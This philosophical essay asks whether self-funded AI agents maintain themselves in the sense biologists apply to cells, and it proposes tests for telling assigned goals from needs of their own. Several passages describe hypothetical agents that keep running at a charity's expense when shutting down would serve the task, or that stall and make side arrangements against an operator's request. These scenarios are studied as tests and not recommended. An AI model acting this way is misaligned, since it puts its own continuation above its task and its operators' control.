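An agent that drops a task or checks its email less often mostly changes its own internal activity. This is much like *E. coli* turning on its genes for digesting lactose when glucose runs out, which Barandiaran and Moreno call adaptive without calling it agency. Paying a hosting bill is an exchange with the environment, but a standing order at a bank does this too, and the price, supplier and service stay the same. An agent that negotiates a lower price or switches supplier changes the terms of every later payment.

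The three equations of Barandiaran and colleagues express this difference. For a self-funded agent, S includes its balance and files, and E includes the state of its suppliers and customers. Q, the conditions of the exchange, includes the price of a model call, the choice of host and the fee a customer has agreed to pay. The two sides can exchange money and computing for years, as the first two equations describe, without either side changing Q.

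The third equation, Δp = H_T(S), describes how the agent changes p, the conditions within its reach. An agent might spend an hour arranging a lower price and then benefit from it for months. The result depends on conditions the agent doesn't control. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cliff diver's muscle movements would have had a very different effect away from the edge. Asking for a discount may work with a small hosting company but not with a provider whose prices are fixed.

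If a supplier cuts its prices for everyone, the price p falls and the agent benefits without having acted. A tester therefore needs to find out who caused the change.

Switching to a cheaper model is harder to classify. The agent pays a different price per call, but it chooses the model from an existing list, so it has arguably not changed the terms of the exchange. Barandiaran and colleagues include constraints inside the system in Q, and they allow that in extreme cases an agent may only be able to halt an exchange. On that reading, the switch could count as a weak form of regulating the coupling. It is weaker evidence than finding a new supplier, because a programmer can write the switch as one line of code.

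Changing the terms doesn't guarantee survival either. If the agent that spends 3 dollars a day and earns 1 moves to a host that charges a dollar a day less, its daily loss falls from 2 dollars to 1. Its money lasts twice as long but still runs out. The new work that reverses the decline also changes the terms of an exchange, in that case with customers.

### Mapping where rescue is possible

An adaptive system may still die, because some shortages are too severe for any action to save it. To interpret a failure, the tester needs to know whether the agent could have survived from its starting conditions.

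Barandiaran and Egbert show how to work this out for a simulated bacterium. They reduce it to two quantities. A is the concentration of the chemicals that make up its metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. The metabolism turns food into more of itself, the reaction can also run backward, and A decays steadily:

dA/dt = k_f F A²/2 − k_b A³/6 − k_d A

The terms on the right stand for growth, the backward reaction and decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_f and k_d to 1 and k_b to 0.45. If F stays at 1.4, the bacterium can settle at A = 7.57, where growth balances the losses, or at A = 0, where it is dead. The tipping point between them is at about A = 1.76. The metabolism recovers if A is above that value and dwindles to nothing if A is below it. If F stays below about 1.09, the bacterium dies however much A it starts with. These limits follow from the reactions and their rates, and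 Barandiaran and Egbert did not choose them directly.

This divides the bacterium's possible states into regions:

| Region | What happens to the bacterium there |
| --- | --- |
| Viable | It survives if the food supply stays as it is |
| Precarious | It dies unless the food supply changes |
| Terminal | It is still alive but will die however the food supply changes |

The terminal region exists because something limits how fast food can increase, such as a membrane it has to pass through. For each state in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would save the bacterium. They call the resulting map a normative field. A bacterium with little food needs only a small increase if it has plenty of A, because it has time, but a large increase if it is also short of A.

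They then let the bacterium swim by running and tumbling like *E. coli*, with random errors in its readings of the food concentration. Three bacteria started at different distances from the richest spot. Two survived, though one of them moved in the wrong direction twice. The third died, even though it was heading toward more food shortly before its death became unavoidable. Barandiaran and Egbert count behaviour as following a norm if its effect correlates positively with the normative field, so a bacterium can follow the norm and still die. They divide the precarious region into an adaptive region, where the bacterium's behaviour can save it, and a futile region, where it can't.

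The same map applies to money. An agent whose income covers its spending is in the viable region. The agent that starts with 60 dollars and needs 12 days to find work is in the futile region if it will only use the expensive model, and in the adaptive region if it will switch to a cheaper one. An agent that has cut all the spending it can and has two days' money left is in the terminal region if customers' payments always take three days to arrive.

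Money has no tipping point like the one at 1.76. An agent that earns 4 dollars a day and spends 3 will recover from a balance of 1 dollar as surely as from 100. But a tier rule meant to protect the agent can create one. Suppose an agent spends 8 dollars a day and earns 10 with the expensive model, but spends 3 and earns 1 with the cheap model. It has 40 dollars when an unexpected bill for 15 takes it below the 30-dollar threshold for switching to the cheap model. It then loses 2 dollars a day and runs out of money in twelve and a half days. If it had kept the expensive model, it would have been back at 40 dollars in about a week.

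McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, describe other boundaries that such a map can include. One separates starting states that lead to survival from those that lead to death. This boundary can exist even when the system could live indefinitely after getting through an initial period. For instance, the profitable agent that receives its 200 dollars only at the end of the week has to start with at least 168 dollars. Another separates states by which limit the system reaches first. If an agent has money for 10 days and a login that expires in 8, saving money won't help it until it has renewed the login.

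McShaffrey and colleagues also observe that most computer models of cells impose the conditions for death from outside, for example by declaring a cell dead when its oxygen falls below a chosen level. An agent's tiers are imposed in the same way. Showing that such a rule works does not settle whether a rule written by someone else can express the agent's own norm.

Even in Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the bacterium's swimming depends only on the food around it, not on the state of its metabolism. They describe this as following a norm blindly, and suggest making the behaviour respond to the metabolic state (A), or to both A and the surrounding food (F). An agent that looked for better-paid work at the same pace with 10 dollars in its wallet as with 10,000 would also be following a norm blindly, and the two-copy experiment with the false balance would detect this.

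### Disturbing the agent on purpose

With such a map, a tester can choose disturbances that the agent has a real chance of surviving. The test should measure the usual direction of the agent's response over many trials, because language models vary from run to run and the swimming bacterium survived despite making mistakes.

A price rise is the clearest way to tell level rules from tendency rules, because it shortens the runway without immediately changing the balance. Suppose the agent with 60 dollars must now pay 14 dollars a day instead of 8. Its daily loss doubles to 12 dollars and its runway halves to 5 days. An agent that waits until it has 30 dollars will do nothing for two and a half days, and will then have only two and a half days left. An agent that responds to its runway will act as soon as its runway estimate reflects the new price. As a control, the tester can raise the price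 of something the agent never buys. If the agent still cuts its costs, it is probably responding to the word "increase" in a message.

A tester can use an expiring login to check whether the agent looks after anything besides money. The login might expire in three days, with the date visible, and the tester would see whether the agent renews it in time. If the tester instead revokes the login without warning and the agent moves to a second provider, the agent may only be following a backup procedure that its designer supplied. The move is good evidence of robustness but little evidence of whether the agent can detect a threat in time to prevent it.

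Showing the agent a false balance tests whether it tracks the display or its actual funds. If it has 60 dollars but economizes because the display reads 3, it is responding to the display. That alone doesn't disqualify it as a self-maintaining agent, since bacteria can also swim toward a chemical they can't digest. A more capable agent would compare the display with its receipts and record of payments and investigate the mismatch.

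Software can produce this error even when no tester induces it. In *ironclad-schedule 0.9.7*, the program substitutes zero if it fails to read the wallet's balance, so one failed lookup is enough to put a well-funded agent in the critical tier. The program then doubles the time until its next check, say from 30 seconds to a minute, so the mistake takes longer to detect. The program can also make the opposite error. The "dead" tier requires a balance below zero for about an hour, but the scheduler always enters the time below zero as zero hours, so it can never classify an agent as dead.

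With the Automaton, a tester should also change the tier label separately from the balance, since the model receives both. If an agent with 60 dollars and a stable income starts urgently asking for work when its label is changed to "critical", it is responding to the label rather than to its finances.

The hardest test uses a threat for which nobody wrote a rule. Automaton agents pay with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. If the coin lost half its value, a wallet with 60 coins would still hold 60, but they would buy only 30 dollars' worth of computing. A rule based on the number of coins would not be triggered, but an agent that reads the news or compares prices might move its remaining money into something safer. A language model has an advantage over a bacterium here, because its training text probably includes many accounts of currencies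 collapsing. Using that knowledge to detect and avoid the danger counts in its favour. The tester only has to make sure that the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

### Battery savers and autoscalers

Some ordinary devices do well on parts of this test. A laptop's battery saver dims the screen and limits background activity when the charge drops to, say, 20%. Many laptops turn it off again when someone plugs them in, so they respond differently to the same charge level depending on whether the battery is charging or draining. On the first clause, that is better than the Automaton's tiers. But the battery saver can only slow the decline, because the laptop can't plug itself in. If the battery runs out, the laptop will start again once somebody charges it.

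An autoscaler is a program that rents more servers when a website gets busy and gives them back when traffic falls. Some autoscalers predict demand from recent traffic and add servers before the site slows down. These appear to meet both clauses, because they detect a harmful trend and reverse it. They also appear to regulate their coupling, because they reverse the trend by changing what they rent from a supplier.

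The autoscaler, though, regulates the website's response time, and it will keep running just as well if every visitor has to wait a minute for a page. A tester can show this by increasing traffic while the agent is short of money. If a self-funded agent uses an ordinary autoscaler and its website has a busy day, the autoscaler may raise the agent's costs from 8 dollars a day to 14, and it will do so whether the agent has 6,000 dollars left or 6.

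## Deciding whose need the regulation serves

Whether a system that regulates its own compute and energy looks after itself depends on what the regulation is for, which we can't tell from how well it works. An autoscaler can be very good at adjusting computing capacity, but it does this to keep somebody's website fast. Much larger systems now regulate the cooling, electricity and processor time that AI runs on. Some of them even improve the conditions of their own operation, but that doesn't show that they look after themselves.

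### AI in charge of cooling, power and compute

A data centre's fans, pumps and chillers use a great deal of electricity, and the best settings for them vary with the weather and the workload. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy under different settings. Engineers then switched the networks' recommendations on and off at a working site, and cooling used 40% less energy when they were on.

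By 2018 the software controlled the equipment directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different actions, and chose the ones that would use the least energy within a set of safety limits. A local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and the operators could take back control at any time. Google DeepMind reported average savings of about 30%. If adaptivity only meant acting ahead of trouble, this software would be more adaptive than the Automaton's tiers, which wait for a balance to cross a threshold.

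Other software controls how much power the computers themselves draw. In 2025 the company Emerald AI tested such a program on 256 graphics processors in Phoenix, Arizona, which were running a mix of AI jobs. The program slowed or paused the jobs that could tolerate delay, and this cut the group's power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand on the local grid. It did this to protect other people's supply, and the processors were not short of power. The slowdown resembles an animal slowing its metabolism in a lean season, except that the animal does so because it is short of food itself.

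AlphaEvolve comes closer to regulating what it depends on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a program in which language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions feed into the next round. One of its results was a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, so choosing better combinations of jobs for each machine reduces waste. VentureBeat reports that the evaluator scored candidate rules using a simulator built on records of past workloads. Google then deployed the winning rule, which has recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

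AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to split up a large matrix multiplication, a basic operation in Gemini, Google's family of language models. It scored each version by its measured running time on TPUs, Google's own chips. The new code ran 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes, it sped up the training of its own components. It has also designed circuits for new TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

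Comparing AlphaEvolve to a brain that improves its own body makes it sound more like a self-maintaining agent than it is, because people set up each run. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the scoring program. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a project that used the same kind of loop to speed up code for graphics processors. People set the objective, the constraints and the rule for accepting a result, and they switched to another family of models when progress stalled. AlphaEvolve has also improved a logistics company's delivery routing by 10.4%, and its loop works the same way whether it is scoring delivery routes or the code that trains its own models.

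OpenAI uses agents to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal measurements that agents succeed without help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct, so these rates may be slightly too high.

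If a training run fails, the researchers lose time and money, but the agent monitoring it loses nothing it needs to keep running. If the run succeeds, it may produce the model that replaces the agent's own. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* describes a closer parallel to an agent that cuts its own costs. It quotes OpenAI as saying that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves OpenAI's models to customers. Serving costs fell by 20%. But OpenAI pays those costs and decides what to do with the savings, and the model would have run just as well on the old software.

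In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. When its battery was charged, a tortoise turned away from very bright light. As the battery ran down, it stopped turning away and could follow the light into a hutch where it recharged. Unlike Google's cooling software, the tortoise regulated its own energy supply, and its behaviour changed with its own state. But if it never reached the hutch, it stopped, undamaged, until somebody charged it.

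In the mid-2000s, researchers in Bristol built EcoBot-II, a robot whose electricity came from bacteria digesting dead flies. The robot had a metabolism of sorts, but that metabolism belonged to the bacteria. People loaded the flies by hand. The robot moved toward light and sent out temperature readings by radio, but neither behaviour helped supply the bacteria with food.

### Guided machines and borrowed purposes

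Barandiaran and Moreno argue that a remotely operated robot is never truly adaptive, however many hazards it avoids, because the adaptivity lies in the person operating it. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to the cooling software. Nobody was choosing its fan speeds, and it would have done the same thing if the operators had left.

For machines that run unattended, Barandiaran and Moreno's point about the thermostat applies instead, since somebody outside the machine chose its target. That person's purpose also determines when the machine counts as broken and which of its parts count as essential. If Google decided to let its data centres run five degrees warmer, the software would hold the warmer temperature, and readings that used to count as failures would count as successes, though the software's own requirements would be unchanged.

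Di Paolo likewise holds that a feedback loop can carry out a purpose it did not generate. The target-seeking missile, which Barandiaran and Moreno mention alongside the thermostat, is perhaps the clearest case. It repeatedly detects and corrects deviations from its course, and if it does this well, it destroys itself. We therefore can't judge whether errors matter to a system from how well it corrects them.

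AlphaEvolve is harder to dismiss because it benefits from some of its own work, but it doesn't do that work because of the benefit. If Google moved AlphaEvolve to another company's language models, it would no longer benefit from faster Gemini training. It would still improve Gemini's training code exactly as before, because the evaluator would still reward faster code.

Google's engineers have also deliberately avoided creating one such loop. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a model that helps Borg decide where to place work. Such a model would usually run on its own servers, but Borg would have scheduled those servers too, so the scheduler and the model would have depended on each other. If the model's servers had failed, the scheduler could have failed with them. To avoid this risk, the engineers built the model directly into the scheduler program. They treated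 as a fault the kind of mutual dependence that Barandiaran and colleagues consider the source of a system's own norm.

The regulation may still serve some self-maintaining system. A lung takes in oxygen that the rest of the body needs, but a lung is not an organism. If Google as a firm maintains itself, its cooling software may serve the firm's own norm as a lung serves an animal's, but it would be a mistake to attribute the firm's needs to the software.

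The argument from outside targets is harder to apply to a self-funded agent. A thermostat's target is unrelated to its survival, but an agent instructed to keep its balance above zero must meet that target to keep running. Its assigned target is therefore also something it needs. An organism's goal state is also what allows it to exist, so the two cases look alike at first. This means we can't rule the agent out by pointing at its target. We have to ask whether it regulates its balance because somebody told it to or because of how it is organized.

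### Can the regulator be a separate part?

Suppose the agent's regulator is a programmer's rule to switch to the cheaper model below 30 dollars. Barandiaran and Moreno required in 2008 that an adaptive system have a partly decoupled regulator, and this rule is certainly distinct from the work it regulates. But in a 2009 footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues count a part with a fixed norm as an outside constraint. They also require the regulation to be emergent, meaning that we can't attribute it to a part in charge of regulating, "a kind of central controller". They thought this was probably logically necessary.

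I think the two papers conflict less than they seem to, although taken at face value Barandiaran asked for a distinct regulator in one and ruled it out in the next. In 2008 Barandiaran and Moreno let the regulator's state vary freely only if a further connection ties that variation back to the metabolism, so that it serves the metabolism. They also said that adaptive agents adjust their behaviour according to how it affects their essential variables. In 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues described a bacterium's swimming machinery as specialized but modulated by the metabolism. On both accounts a regulator can be a distinct part, as long as the rest of the system can change how it regulates.

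This reading has a drawback. A bacterium that swims toward certain chemicals regardless of the state of its metabolism seems to qualify under the 2008 paper, because its regulator is partly decoupled. It probably doesn't qualify under the 2009 footnote, at least for that behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues do count a bacterium as an agent, but its swimming depends on its metabolism.

| Regulator | Distinct from what it regulates? | Can the rest of the system change how it regulates? |
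| --- | --- | --- |
| A bacterium's swimming machinery, modulated by its metabolism | Partly | Yes |
| A balance threshold fixed in code | Yes | No |
| A balance threshold the agent can rewrite | Yes | Yes, if it rewrites the threshold in response to its own situation |
| A tendency the model learned in training | Not within the model | What it does, yes; the weights behind it, no |

A fixed threshold fails for a practical reason as well as a philosophical one. If a price rise doubles the agent's daily loss, the agent needs to act at 60 dollars to get as much warning as 30 dollars used to give, but the rule still triggers at 30. In that sense the rule is outside the agent's influence, even if it is stored on the agent's own server.

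The Automaton can edit most of its own code, so it may be able to influence such a rule. The reason for the edit matters. If the agent raises the threshold to 60 because its runway has shortened, the rule has started to depend on the state of the system it protects. If it raises the threshold because its creator asked it to, the norm is still assigned, even though the agent made the edit.

Now suppose the agent economizes without a written rule, because its language model learned in training to be careful when money is running out. Barandiaran and Moreno would have trouble finding a distinct regulator here, since the tendency is spread across weights that are also used to write the agent's emails and do its paid work. The agent more easily satisfies the 2009 footnote, because the model can consider the balance, prices, customers and unfinished jobs together instead of applying a fixed threshold.

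But the model may not be part of the agent. If the agent is the loop with its files and wallet, it rents the weights from a company that also supplies them to thousands of other customers, and nothing the agent does produces or repairs them. When it runs short and switches to a cheaper model, it may lose its caution just when it needs it. The caution would more plausibly belong to the agent if it kept notes on its past shortages and spent cautiously because of them, whichever model it was using.

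Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come from outside. People get social norms from others, internalize them and act on them, and succeeding or failing by those norms usually affects the person. Perhaps an agent could internalize thrift in the same way. But only an individual can internalize a norm, and Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for having norms, so internalized thrift can't be used to show that a self-funded agent is an individual.

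### Evolution wrote rules too

A bacterium does not design the mechanisms that regulate it. Barandiaran and Moreno themselves write that the early mechanisms of adaptivity are "mostly genetically specified", so selection among its ancestors determined much of what a bacterium responds to before it existed. If a survival rule can't be an agent's own because a programmer wrote it, it is hard to see how the rules in a bacterium's genes can be the bacterium's own.

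A system can have both an assigned norm and a norm of its own, and the same behaviour can serve both. For example, farmers have bred dairy cows for centuries to give more milk than a calf could drink, so a cow's appetite is partly the product of human purposes and serves them every day. But the cow's hunger also serves the cow, which would starve without food whatever the farmer wanted. This makes it difficult to argue that only a programmer's rule serves somebody else, on the grounds that a programmer has purposes and evolution does not.

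Natural selection does not reliably favour an organism's survival either. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water, swim upstream, spawn and die. If a regulator's origin decided whose need it served, we might have to say that the salmon's regulators served its offspring or its genes, and never the salmon. Barandiaran and colleagues cannot give this answer, because they want to avoid explaining agency by the "selfishness" of a replicating molecule.

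Their definition concerns how a system is organized now, not who or what put it together. In a footnote they accept that an agent's development and evolution may depend heavily on a community of other agents. They also welcome attempts to build simple cells in the laboratory. If chemists made a cell that produced its own membrane and swam toward food, it would be odd to deny that the cell had a norm of its own because chemists had made it.

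I find this objection convincing, but it answers only one argument against the agent. That a programmer wrote a rule is not a good reason to deny that the rule expresses the agent's own norm. However, a thermostat also has a designer, and disregarding that fact does not give it a stake in the temperature of the room. The positive case has to rest on how the agent is organized now.

An operator who is still present also differs from a designer whose work is finished. The breeders who shaped a cow's ancestors can't change its appetite today, but an operator can often replace an agent's instructions overnight, and the cooling software's operators could take over whenever they chose. An account based on present organization can include this control because it exists now. The control isn't decisive, since a doctor can alter a patient's appetite with a drug and the patient is still an agent. It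 matters more whether the agent has any need, apart from the operator's wishes, that still affects its behavior when those wishes change.

### Agents without a norm of their own

Many definitions of agency do not require a system to have a norm of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues list several from robotics and AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, a definition that includes thermostats. Pattie Maes defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. In 1995, Randall Beer required an agent to have a body and to pursue goals by its own actions over a long interaction with its surroundings, but the goals could be "internal or external".

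The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by attributing them to it. On this view, it doesn't matter where a goal came from or whether the system needs to achieve it. We can predict the cooling software quite well by supposing that it wants to save energy and believes a certain pump setting will do so. We could treat a self-funded agent the same way, whether or not its creator had told it to stay solvent.

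Barandiaran and colleagues complain that most such definitions depend on terms like "goal", "action" and "perception" without explaining them. To find out whether something is an agent, we would first need to know whether it has goals, which is most of what we wanted to find out. Someone who prefers a goal-based account can answer by defining a goal through behaviour, as a result that the system reaches from many starting points, and by another route when its usual one is blocked. This definition is usable, and many AI systems satisfy it.

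People also pose a problem for the requirement that an agent have its own norm. A hunger striker acts deliberately, and for a long time, against what the body needs. If agency required a standard set by the body's survival, hunger strikers would count as less than agents, which can't be right. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that people acquire and that belong to other self-sustaining forms of life, psychological or cultural, without insisting on a direct link to the body's survival. The hunger striker may be protecting a way of life or a sense of self. This accounts for the hunger striker but loosens the requirement, because we now have to work out which patterns of thought and habit sustain themselves.

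The dispute is partly about the word "agent". The cooling software may well be an agent in Beer's or Dennett's sense, and its engineers lose nothing by calling it one. Calling it a self-maintaining agent is a stronger claim. It implies that the system has something to maintain on its own account, which requires a norm of its own. A system that meets only the weaker definition can still spend money, resist obstacles and cause damage as it flexibly pursues an assigned goal, even though it has no need of its own.

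### Changing the instruction, the operator and the task

The imaginary change to AlphaEvolve suggests a way to test a real agent. In ordinary operation, the instruction, the operator's wishes, the task and the agent's need to keep running all require the agent to avoid running out of money. The tester has to set up cases where they require different behavior and see which one the regulation follows.

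The simplest change is to delete the instruction to survive. For the Automaton, that means removing the order to earn its keep, the tier labels, any talk of death and the thresholds in the code, while leaving the true balance in view. If the agent then lets its money run out, the instruction was probably the reason it had been economizing. If it carries on economizing, the reason might still be the task, since it can't finish a paid job without money. So the tester should also try an agent that has completed its task and has nothing else to do. Small changes of wording can alter how a language model behaves, so it's worth trying several versions of the prompt before drawing a conclusion.

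An agent that looks for income with no instruction to survive and no work to do is most likely following a tendency from training. That would not yet establish a norm of its own, because the model may have absorbed the habit from training text in which people worry about money. The tester can learn more by changing what the agent actually needs. Suppose a sponsor has prepaid its computing for a year, and the agent can verify this. An agent that responds to its needs should focus less on its balance and more on the sponsor's contract. One that keeps saving money it no longer needs resembles the mutant bacterium that swims toward a sugar it can't digest.

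Next, the tester can change what the operator wants. Suppose an agent has 60 dollars and loses 6 a day. Its operator, who previously asked it to save, now asks it to give 48 dollars to a charity, which would leave it enough money for two days. If it pays at once and makes no other adjustment, its saving served the operator. If it pays and then looks urgently for new income, something besides the operator's wish for savings is affecting it. It may also object or ask to pay in instalments. As a control, the tester can make the same request about 48 dollars in an account that the agent manages for someone else and can't use for its own costs. A model trained to query large payments will query both requests.

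Obedience here doesn't prove that an agent has no norm of its own. A trained dog will leave food alone on command even when it is hungry. The tester should look for signs of a competing norm, such as delays, side arrangements or a quicker return to saving afterwards, and see whether they grow as the agent gets closer to running out of resources.

Barandiaran and colleagues, citing Rohde and John Stewart, warn that behaviour alone is much weaker evidence for agency than a study of the mechanisms that produce it. These mechanisms are often easier to study in software than in animals, because a tester can read the code, search the stored files for instructions and swap the model for another. If the urgent search for income disappears whenever a particular line is removed from the prompt, the tester can trace the search to that line.

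The most revealing test is one where the agent does its task best by shutting down. Suppose its only job is to leave as much money as possible to a charity on Friday. It has 60 dollars on Monday morning, spends 8 dollars a day and earns 2. If it arranges the payment and shuts down at once, the charity gets 60 dollars. If it runs until Friday morning, the charity gets 36. An agent that regulates its balance to serve the task should stop on Monday, while one that regulates it to keep running has a reason to continue.

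An agent might also keep itself running because it expected to find better-paid work by Wednesday, or because it miscalculated. The tester can rule out the expectation by fixing the agent's income in advance, and can check for miscalculation by giving it the same figures for a different agent and asking what that agent should do. If it recommends that the other agent shut down on Monday but keeps itself running until Friday, neither the task nor the arithmetic can explain the difference.

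## Checking whether the system rebuilds what keeps it running

An agent that ran until Friday at the charity's expense, when no task required it, would be spending money to keep itself running. But it would still be a program on a computer that people built and repair. A self-maintaining agent has to produce at least some of what keeps it running, and a system can regulate its supply of compute and energy very well without doing that.

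### From a flame to a bacterium

The philosopher Mark Bickhard compares a candle flame with a bacterium. The flame's heat keeps it hot enough to burn, vaporizes more wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. Bickhard calls the flame self-maintaining in the limited sense that it helps sustain the conditions it depends on. But it has only one way of doing this, and it goes out when the wax runs out. A bacterium can switch between ways of sustaining itself, such as running and tumbling. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change.

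An agent loop whose work pays for its next model call looks a lot like a flame. If it can also switch to a cheaper model, move to another host or look for new customers, it seems more like a bacterium. Barandiaran and Moreno likewise treat switching between alternatives, and adjusting them to outside changes, as the essence of adaptivity.

A bacterium also differs from a flame in that it builds the flagella it swims with and the receptors that control them. In many old gas heaters, a small pilot flame keeps itself supplied with gas by heating a metal probe, which generates an electric current that holds the gas valve open. An engineer could add a valve that opened wider whenever the flame began to shrink, and a spare cylinder that took over when the main one ran low. The flame would then have a regulated supply and two ways of surviving, but it would not make or mend the valve, and it would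 go out if the valve jammed shut.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give a precise account of what the bacterium has and the pilot flame lacks. They distinguish processes, which transform things or use them up, from constraints, which shape a process without the process altering them. More exactly, C is a constraint on a process that turns A into B, over a time scale τ, if it meets two conditions:

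- The result B is different when C acts on the process.
- The features of C that make this difference stay the same over τ.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the flow of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body. Their shape doesn't change in the time blood takes to circulate, but it does change over months, so they count as a constraint only on the shorter time scale.

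Constraints wear out in the long run, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the other shapes the process that makes or repairs it. A cell's machinery for copying genes and building proteins is a good example:

RNA building blocks → RNA (constraint: RNA polymerase)

amino acids → RNA polymerase (constraint: ribosomes)

RNA polymerase is the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Copying doesn't use it up, but it eventually breaks down. Ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, make more of it. Ribosomes break down too, and the cell needs the polymerase to replace them because they consist largely of RNA that the polymerase makes.

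Montévil and Mossio call this kind of mutual dependence closure. In a closed set, every constraint depends directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. The set also must not be divisible into two sets that are each closed.

A closed system can still depend heavily on things outside itself. Montévil and Mossio draw a network of five constraints in which C2, C3 and C4 form the closed set. C5 helps produce members of that set but depends on none of them, so it belongs to the environment. C1 depends on the set but contributes nothing to it, so it isn't a member either.

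Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use closure to explain why the parts of an organism have functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. Their account covers systems that are both closed and differentiated, meaning that their parts make different contributions. It doesn't cover a flame, which has no such parts.

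### Why circulating money is not closure

In these terms, a self-funded agent's balance is not a constraint, because the agent spends it. A close equivalent is ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell. Montévil and Mossio point out that ATP is not a constraint on a reaction that uses its energy, since the reaction consumes it. An agent that manages its balance controls a flow through the system, and it can do this very well without rebuilding anything that channels the flow.

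The system's work does earn money that buys compute for more work, though. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider whether a cycle of this kind is enough to give a system a purpose of its own. Their example is the water cycle, in which clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers and lakes, and water from the lakes forms new clouds. Each stage helps to keep the others going, and some writers have concluded that the cycle does have such a purpose.

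Mossio and Bich argue that the water cycle does not maintain itself the way a cell does. Each stage of the water cycle turns into the next under external constraints, such as the sun's heat and the shape of the land. In a cell, the constraints maintain one another by channelling the flow of matter and energy. The water cycle does partly shape the land, since rivers carve valleys, but rain would still fall and run downhill without those valleys.

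The agent's money behaves much like the water. The code, the model, the host and the market determine how it circulates, and its circulation produces none of them. By regulating the supply, the agent can slow the money down, speed it up or send it to a different supplier. This controls the cycle better, but the loop would be a self-maintaining agent only if it regenerated constraints that it depends on.

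### A map of what the agent depends on

The table lists what a typical self-funded agent needs. The last two columns give the nearest counterpart in a free-living bacterium and whether the bacterium makes it. The counterparts are rough, but they help distinguish between what any organism takes from outside and what it has to make itself.

| Item | Does the loop depend on it? | Does the loop regenerate it? | Counterpart in a bacterium | Does the bacterium make it? |
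| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory files | Yes, for its working methods and customer records | Yes, by rewriting them | Chemical traces of recent conditions | Yes |
| Code | Yes | Only if it can edit its code | Genes | Yes, by copying and repairing them |
| Hosting contract | Yes | Partly, by paying each bill | A habitable place | No |
| Balance | Yes | Yes, while it earns | A stock of fuel | No, it takes fuel in |
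| Model weights | Yes | No | Enzymes | Yes |
| Chips | Yes | No | Ribosomes and other machinery | Yes |
| Power | Yes | No | Energy from food or light | No |
| Human maintainers | Yes | No | Repair enzymes | Yes |

The agent's lack of control over electricity is one of its least important weaknesses here, though it may look like the most serious. No organism makes its own energy, and many can't make all their own ingredients. People, for example, have to get vitamin C from food. But organisms do make the machinery that uses this energy and these ingredients.

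A self-funded agent is best at managing its balance and its hosting, but a bacterium finds the counterparts of these in its surroundings. The agent does nothing to produce its weights, its chips or the people who repair them, while a bacterium has to make the equivalent of all these itself.

Montévil and Mossio's account counts against saying that an agent replaces its own chips when its payments help the hosting company buy new ones. In their account, a constraint depends *directly* on another only if the other acts on the last step of making or maintaining it. Their example is a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The cooks and hunters need each other, but other processes follow the hunting before it sustains anyone, so its contribution is probably indirect. Montévil and Mossio therefore treat such a group as more loosely connected than an organism. An agent's payment is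 even further from the last step, in which a technician fits the new chip.

Size also matters. A single cell usually doesn't count as a constraint on what an organ does, because the organ would do the same without it. Likewise, a hosting company would replace its chips on the same schedule if it lost a customer who spends 8 dollars a day. A fleet of agents that rented half the data centre would affect that schedule, though only indirectly.

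A chip may also last for years, while the agent has existed for a few weeks and has never needed a new one. Montévil and Mossio say that a description of closure has to cover a period long enough to include slow upkeep, such as bone maintenance in a mammal, as well as fast upkeep. For an agent that lasts only weeks, it might be fairer to treat the chip as part of the environment, like the rock under a lichen. But an agent has less to maintain if its parts decay less during its lifetime.

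The agent's files offer the strongest case for self-maintenance. If an Automaton uses its notes to decide how to edit its code, and the code determines how it writes its notes, then the two depend on each other and seem to form a small closed set. The weights and chips are like C5, since they contribute to the set without depending on it. A log that nobody ever reads is like C1, since it contributes nothing to the set.

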